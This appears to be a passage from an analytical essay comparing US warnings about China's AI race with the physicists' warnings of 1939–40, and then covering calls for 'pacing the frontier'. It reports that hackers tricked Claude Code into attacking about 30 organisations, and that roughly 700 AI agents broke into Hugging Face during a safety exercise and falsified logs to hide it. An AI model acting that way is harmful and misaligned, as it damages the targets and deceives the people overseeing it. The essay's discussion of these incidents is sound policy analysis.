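He concluded that well-enforced controls would determine whether the world became "bipolar", with both countries having such AI, or "unipolar", with only America and its allies having it. He asked the government to enforce the controls and extend them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

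Amodei's argument is much more detailed than any other warning here, and others can check its figures. He took the figure of 50,000 chips from outside analysts and said he could not be certain of it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) later told a House committee that DeepSeek reported training its underlying model on H800s, which it had probably obtained before the United States banned them in October 2023. That fits Amodei's view that the early controls had been too loose.

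The argument depends heavily on timing. A week after the essay, Amodei agreed in an interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), that China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI takes until 2040, the controls might delay China only in the years that matter least, while giving Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, a protected market.

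Amodei also told Schneider how he reconciled the policy with his fear of a race. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. If America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still lead by eighteen months. He admitted that this might be futile.

### Chhabra's testimony and the two scenarios

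In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, warned a Senate subcommittee about China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* noted that Chhabra, who had worked in the Biden White House, was now faulting that administration for acting too slowly. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, said that the Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. As evidence he cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi urged officials to "face up to the gap" in AI. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. China's strength was electricity, since in 2024 it had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States.

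He also described a spying campaign that Anthropic had detected in September. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, who tricked its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. This is good evidence that the Chinese state will use AI against other countries, but it does not show how good Chinese AI is, because the hackers used an American model.

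Chhabra wanted stricter controls on chips, including the H200, which was more powerful than the H20, and fewer gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. He asked Congress and the administration to consider barring companies headquartered in China from frontier American models, and he proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI among allies. MeriTalk reported that senators of both parties agreed the country must do more. Later that month, Trump nevertheless said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

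The rules that followed in January 2026 required a US laboratory to test the chips and capped exports at half of domestic sales, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who had written a newspaper article with Amodei, told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Amodei, speaking at Davos, compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is too strong, because chips have many peaceful uses and, by Amodei's earlier account, tens of thousands of them would not decide the contest. But a cap of half of American sales could allow China to buy far more than tens of thousands.

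Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, said American models were at least several months ahead and argued that acting now might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its evidence was mostly about how Chinese companies kept up. American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the law did not cover. Chinese companies had also used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huawei was expected to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

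Anthropic asked the government to close loopholes in the rules on chips and equipment, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. It objected to the word "race" because there is no finish line at which one side wins. It then described the contest for leadership as "in large part a race for compute" (computing power).

The paper also argues that a lead would improve safety, because when rivals are nearly even, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments hesitate to regulate. But a lead over China would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from competing with each other. Amodei's answer, in the interview with Schneider, was that a single law could bind all the American companies. A lead would then make AI safer only if Congress passed such a law, which is not among the paper's three requests. The lead was also still too small for Amodei's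 plan in May 2026, since a six-month pause might have used up all of it.

### Building faster or slowing the rival

The physicists pursued both aims too. Before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, Szilárd and Wigner wanted to stop Belgium from selling uranium to Germany, and Szilárd spent more than a year trying to keep fission research unpublished.

| Warning | Main request | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd and Wigner's first plan, July 1939 | Warn Belgium about its uranium | Slow the rival |
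| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | A contact for the physicists, a supply of ore, help with funds | Build faster, on a small scale |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Start production at once | Build faster |
| Altman, 2017 (reported) | Billions of dollars for OpenAI | Build faster |
| Schmidt's commission, 2021 | More research and military spending; controls on chip machinery | Both |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power | Build faster |
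| Wang, January 2025 | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" | Build faster |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Fewer state laws, copyright freedom, infrastructure, exports | Build faster, with some controls |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Well-enforced chip controls | Slow the rival |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | Controls on chips, machinery and access to models | Slow the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Close loopholes, deter distillation, promote American exports | Mainly slow the rival |

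The closest precedent for chip controls is therefore the secrecy campaign, especially the 1940 decision to withhold Fermi's measurement of graphite. That decision may have helped to keep German scientists committed to heavy water and had almost no drawbacks, which counts in favour of Amodei's approach. However, the Germans didn't know what the Americans were withholding, whereas Chinese officials know which chips they cannot buy and can pay their own companies to develop replacements.

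Anthropic asks for speed as well as delay. Amodei's entente was supposed to scale quickly, and he told Schneider that some acceleration would be necessary. The company also builds frontier models, so a government that accepted all its advice would slow China without limiting how fast Anthropic could go.

### The charge that the race story serves business

Transformer argues that technology companies have used the race with China to win contracts, avoid regulation and attract investment, though it accepts that some of the people warning about China are sincere. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the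 lead on AI". Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's thinking on chips.

The critics also direct this charge at Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's argument as preferring that all-powerful AI be owned by Americans rather than the Chinese. Amodei had written that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that he wanted to prevent military dominance without denying anyone the medical and economic benefits of AI.

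Chhabra gave the most direct answer. In September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese entities, a decision he said put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". Giving up paying customers is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But Chhabra also wanted the government to consider the same restriction for the whole industry, which would stop competitors from taking those customers, and the chip controls he supported would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The ban also fits poorly with Amodei's statement to Schneider in February that American companies should rent powerful models to China for work such as drug development.

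The opponents of chip controls also have interests of their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", a remark quoted in House testimony by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang and Amodei both describe China as a close competitor. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, and Amodei's company would face weaker Chinese competition if those sales were blocked.

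Having something to gain from a warning does not make it true or false. The speaker's interest matters most when the policy requested does not follow from the warning. If China's main weakness is a shortage of chips, it makes sense to restrict its access to them, whoever proposes it. But the claim that China wants to lead in AI by 2030 gives little reason to change American copyright law, so OpenAI's own interest is the more obvious explanation for its request.

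Scientists in 1939 wanted money too. Harteck later said he wrote to the German army about fission because science lacked support. Altman's reported pitch in 2017 resembles Harteck's letter more than Einstein's. Szilárd also needed funds, but only a few thousand dollars for graphite and experiments.

### How the warnings compare with those of 1939 and 1940

Einstein's letter went to Roosevelt by hand, and Frisch and Peierls wanted even rumours of their memorandum suppressed in case they set a German scientist thinking. Most of the AI warnings appeared in newspapers, on websites or in the records of Congress, where Chinese officials can read them, so they are more likely to provoke the rival. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant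 said that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. But outsiders can check a public claim, while Altman's private one went unreported for almost nine years.

Britain was at war with Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. The United States was at peace when Einstein signed his letter, but Germany invaded Poland before Sachs could deliver it. China is a major trading partner of the United States, so the government has to weigh warnings about China against American companies' sales there, a choice Roosevelt never faced with Germany. American policy has wavered as a result. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith recounts that the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July and approved sales of the H200 in December.

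Most of the requests have also become more expensive. Einstein's letter led to $6,000 for experiments, and the MAUD Committee put the cost of a plant at about £5 million. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion dollars, based on a forecast. Chip controls, by contrast, cost the government comparatively little, because companies bear most of the expense in lost sales.

The physicists were more candid about what they didn't know. Frisch and Peierls said they had no information about a German bomb, and Einstein called a bomb "much less certain" than a chain reaction. Amodei similarly calls his strategy a guess. Chhabra told the Senate that the national security stakes were "no longer conjecture or speculative", though what China would do with a lead in AI is still conjecture.

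The refugees had little standing with the governments they warned. British security rules kept Frisch and Peierls off the MAUD Committee, and Briggs tried to exclude Szilárd and Fermi from a meeting about their own work. The AI executives have far better access. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became one of Trump's senior technology officials. The executives also control the work. By 1945 Szilárd could do little more than petition the president, whereas Altman and Amodei could each slow down the AI company he runs without asking the government, though competitors could carry on.

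## How far China fits the warnings

"China is racing" can mean that Chinese models are close to the American frontier, that the Chinese state is running a crash programme for AGI, or that a small lead in AI would give one country lasting dominance. Each claim needs different evidence. Most independent tests in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Public evidence does not show a crash programme. The claim about lasting dominance is a forecast, and most of the urgency in the warnings comes from it.

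### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so foreign testers can examine them directly. The testers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as the time since an American model first did equally well.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 the group reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later, though the margins of error overlapped. Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than China with America, but this made little difference in the spring because the leading open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen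 3.6 Max scored slightly below Kimi. Epoch had found a gap of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, assuming that a model is more likely to answer correctly the more its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

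DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are better evidence because a company can tune its models to public ones, even by accident. CAISI built PortBench and belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

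The often-quoted gap of four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that covers only hacking. The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The testers also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no defenders, and AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so China was catching up on these tasks.

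Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes for the answer they prefer. Six days later, the British and American governments' testers published much weaker results for K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best American models did about 20 times.

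K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users can't do. The gap is therefore smaller than the tests measured for a criminal choosing between the public versions.

| Tester | Date (2026) | Model | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
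| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI (2026) | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6–7 months |

These figures do not form a single trend, because the tests differ and because the gap shrinks whenever a Chinese company releases a model and grows whenever an American one does. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leading Chinese model 47, and suggested the gap could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which accounts for part of the difference.

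China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is a difference in scores, which can be small even when the lag is many months. For example, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but CAISI placed it eight months behind overall.

### Chips and borrowed progress

The gap in computing power is much larger. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites a study that projects an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightens its controls. Both estimates are large, but they probably count different things, because tighter controls should widen the gap.

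China can stay about six months behind the United States with so few chips partly because it is following. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and obtain smuggled American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. Nobody can test that estimate directly, and Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

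The American government began a rough test of the idea on 19 November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes these details to unnamed people. If they are right, the small gap is weaker evidence than it seems that China could take the lead, because a company that keeps up by copying its rivals would have no one to copy once it passed them.

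### Is the Chinese state running a crash programme?

China's published plans do not describe the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it is meant to get industries to use a technology, and its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but says only that the government will "explore development paths" for it.

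China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something less dramatic than an American would.

Published plans are weak evidence on their own, since the Manhattan Project did not appear in any. Belfield's three signs of a sprint (computing power, government spending and researchers who stop publishing) are harder to hide.

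Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI on the American model would need. Moonshot, one of China's best laboratories, rents chips from foreign providers and was looking for more in Europe in November. If the government had treated AGI as an emergency, it would probably have found domestic chips for Moonshot.

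The evidence on money is mixed. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, according to Anthropic, and Bank of China has announced a trillion-yuan investment. But much of this pays for chip factories and the use of AI in industry. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Chinese companies still publish most of their models, though Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best ones private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. These signs are as ambiguous as German secrecy was in 1940. They could point to a secret programme, but they could equally mean that the companies want to make money and the government worries about spies.

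The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But their ambitions don't amount to a state programme, and Chinese scientists disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world, so neither expects larger language models alone to produce it.

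Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection with the military. Both may be right, since an army can download an open-weight model without any tie to the company that made it. In either case, military use of AI falls well short of a crash programme for AGI.

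*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who goes further than most critics. He concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote, so the two should not count as independent sources. His conclusion fits China's published plans and scattered computing power, but it fits less well with Chinese executives' statements that they want AGI. A state could also start a programme quickly with the laboratories it already has.

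### Would a small lead last?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Such warnings hold only if the rival is close and a lead of a few months can become permanent. People who think a lead can become permanent call this a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

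Anthropic describes how a lead might grow. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods. As models take over more of AI research, the best models help to build their successors, and the lead widens. In the future Anthropic hopes for, abilities that appear in American models in 2028 do not reach China until 2029 or 2030. Military effects would also come fast, because a government could deploy a new ability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

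Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes this reasoning in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. His main objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. He has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

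Ding expects AI to need the same kind of reorganisation, even when it helps to build itself. He cites three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. He also argues that China is worse than America at spreading technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong suppliers such as Alibaba. If he is right, Chinese models could match American ones without giving China the lead in using them.

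Some of his other points are weaker. He mocks Anthropic for supposedly moving its forecast for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but Anthropic wrote that it expects such AI to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier date. He makes a stronger point when he says that Anthropic's two scenarios, an American lead or authoritarian dominance, leave out a great deal. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, so the world may not divide into an American system and a Chinese one.

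The best objection to Ding's essay came from a reader, who said Ding had not taken seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly. The history of electricity shows how long people take to reorganise around a new technology, but electricity could not improve itself as AI might. Three engineers tidying up code are weak evidence of what happens when AI does most AI research. Hacking also needs little reorganisation, because a small team can use a new model on the day it gets one. But defenders can use new models too. With Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

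The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a lead in AI would not last. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, about eight times as long as the present gap in AI, and could not stop the Soviet Union from building one. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this comparison and predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American superintelligence. It makes an exception for an advantage large enough to be decisive at once. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but also questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

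The value of a six-month lead therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development faster than a follower can copy the results. Nobody has measured this, so such a lead could matter enormously or very little.

### How the race story could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true. American officials say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, and they restrict China's access to chips while American companies build faster. Chinese officials who had been planning for AI as a technology like electricity could conclude that they must not lose, and start their own AGI programme. American officials could then cite that programme as proof that they were right.

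The risk is greatest if both governments believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because each would have reason to do almost anything to avoid coming second. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either side to consider attacking the other's data centres. It also suggests that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American-designed chips.

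So far there is only slight evidence that this is happening. China's new Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. DeepSeek is moving its work to Huawei's chips, but Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the export controls. The same evidence would exist if China had meant to race all along. The argument is still a good reason to be careful about what a warning claims. Beijing learns little from a report that Chinese models are six months behind, but a claim that the winner will dominate the world gives it a reason to race.

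### What the German comparison gets right and wrong

No foreign scientist could test the German uranium project during the war, but the British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. The comparison with Germany therefore fails on the question of ability, and an adviser who exaggerates what Chinese models can do has much less excuse than the physicists had.

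The comparison works much better for the rival government's intentions. Historians still disagree about what the German scientists wanted, and foreign governments have far less evidence about what Chinese leaders want. They are also prone to Arthur Compton's mistake of judging a rival by American ambitions. Transformer similarly argues that American policymakers have projected their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China.

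The lack of a crash programme is less reassuring in China's case than in Germany's. German physicists could not separate uranium or build a large reactor without the state, so the army's decision in 1942 effectively ended the danger. Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier without a crash programme, and they may build very powerful AI whatever is in the Five-Year Plan.

In the threshold calculation, a programme averts 80% of the loss from a rival's success but does 7 units of harm. If the loss would be 100 units, the programme is worthwhile when the rival's chance of success is above 8.75%, but if the loss would be only 10 units, that chance must be above 87.5%. The most important unknown is therefore how much damage a Chinese lead would do.

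## Calls for restraint from people who had warned about China

In September 2026 Amodei, who had spent almost two years urging Washington to keep China behind in AI, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Altman publicly agreed. Neither man withdrew what he had said about China, and Amodei repeated his warning in the essay.

Someone can call for a slowdown without regretting an earlier warning. Einstein partly regretted having warned Roosevelt, but Franck and Szilárd asked for restraint in 1945 without saying they had been wrong to fear Germany, the fear that had led them to work on the bomb. Amodei's position is closer to theirs, although Germany had surrendered by the time they objected and China is still competing.

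### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for his change of policy. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He also thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

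His other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into it during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

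Both reasons concern what American companies are building rather than anything new about China. Rotblat, by contrast, left Los Alamos in 1944 because he had learned that the Germans were not working on a bomb. In the threshold calculation, Rotblat had lowered his estimate of the rival's chance of success, whereas Amodei has raised his estimate of the harm that a country's own programme might do. Someone can therefore accept everything Amodei says about China and still conclude that American companies should go more slowly.

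Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, because it excuses the three years in which the company caught up with OpenAI, but it is reasonable as a claim about research.

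### The three steps

By "pacing" Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders check that they have done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
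2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A company that built a markedly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself and delay one large training run by six weeks.

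Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long these measures would delay AI progress. He estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland calls the estimates highly uncertain and thinks the last is slightly too low. If they are roughly right, Anthropic has slowed down very little so far.

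In May 2026 Anthropic argued that a lead over China would make AI safer, but it did not ask for a law to stop American companies from racing each other. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. By November he wanted limits on how fast companies could use AI to build better AI.

### What he still says about China

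Amodei wrote in September that China taking the lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He asked the government to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models without permission. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible". In November he still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and said his third step was to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

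Amodei's plan relies on the American lead over China to allow time for a slowdown, much as he had told Schneider in February 2025. But on most tests the lead is only four to eight months, and he wants an extra year or two. He expects chip controls to widen the lead over the next three to five years, while the swarm he fears could arrive in six to twelve months, so export controls alone can't give him that time soon enough. For the plan to work, either China has to slow down too, or its companies have to fall behind when American companies stop giving them new models to copy.

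### Altman, Schmidt and Wang

Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He had reportedly cited China when asking for public money, and his company had cited it when asking for relief from state laws, so this was a real change in what he asked for. However, he endorsed pacing but not Amodei's whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes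 Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker proposal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a model OpenAI had not released.

Schmidt and Wang had earlier argued against one kind of race. In March 2025, less than two months after Wang's advertisement about winning the "AI war", they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI on the grounds that China would try to stop America from building a decisive weapon. China could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. The three thought this threat would deter any country from a bid for dominance, and called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

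They objected to a crash programme mainly because it would provoke China. They still wanted the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and to control where advanced chips went. Schmidt's commission had asked in 2021 for research money and military spending, not a secret project to build AGI, so his position changed less than it might seem. The paper is good evidence that someone can take the Chinese threat seriously and still oppose a crash programme.

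None of these men said that it had been wrong to warn about China. Amodei came closest to self-criticism in his November essay, where he admitted that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" in trying to lead the field without speeding it up, but he thought its record supported the strategy. In June he had written that the measures people worried about safety had requested earlier, including chip controls, were not enough but had seemed to be all that was possible. This view is closer to that of Wigner, who wished the government had done more and sooner, than to Einstein's.

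It may also be too early for regret like Einstein's. He expressed his only after learning that Germany had failed to build a bomb, and nobody yet knows how China's AI effort will turn out.

### The employees' letter and the Szilárd petition

In July, before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Accounts of what it asked for differ slightly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say the employees called on governments to pace frontier development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says the letter called for preparing to pace it if necessary, which would make the request conditional, as Szilárd's final petition was.

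Szilárd and the 69 other signers had to send their petition through army channels, where it stalled, but the employees could publish their letter. Oppenheimer did not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos, while Amodei adopted the employees' phrase within two months and linked to their website. Amodei's support gives the letter more influence than the petition had, but it also lets companies define pacing.

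The employees' letter was also better timed than the petition. They wrote while their companies still needed them to build the systems they were worried about, whereas by the time of the petition the government had already decided to use the bomb and needed little more from the Met Lab. Mowshowitz reports that news of the Hugging Face attack then alarmed many people who were debating the letter.

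The case for acting was less settled than the signers' alarm suggests. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found evidence that companies were moving quickly towards fully automated AI research. They thought it much less clear how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, whereas the Met Lab scientists could be sure from 16 July that the bomb worked. Fist and colleagues recommended preparing to pace, for example by setting thresholds in advance, but were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

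### Coxon and Rotblat

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

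Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret from his colleagues and first explained them publicly forty years later. Coxon gave his reasons on the day he left and repeated them to newspapers and television. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports the exchange). Nobody at Los Alamos in 1944 could have said anything similar in public.

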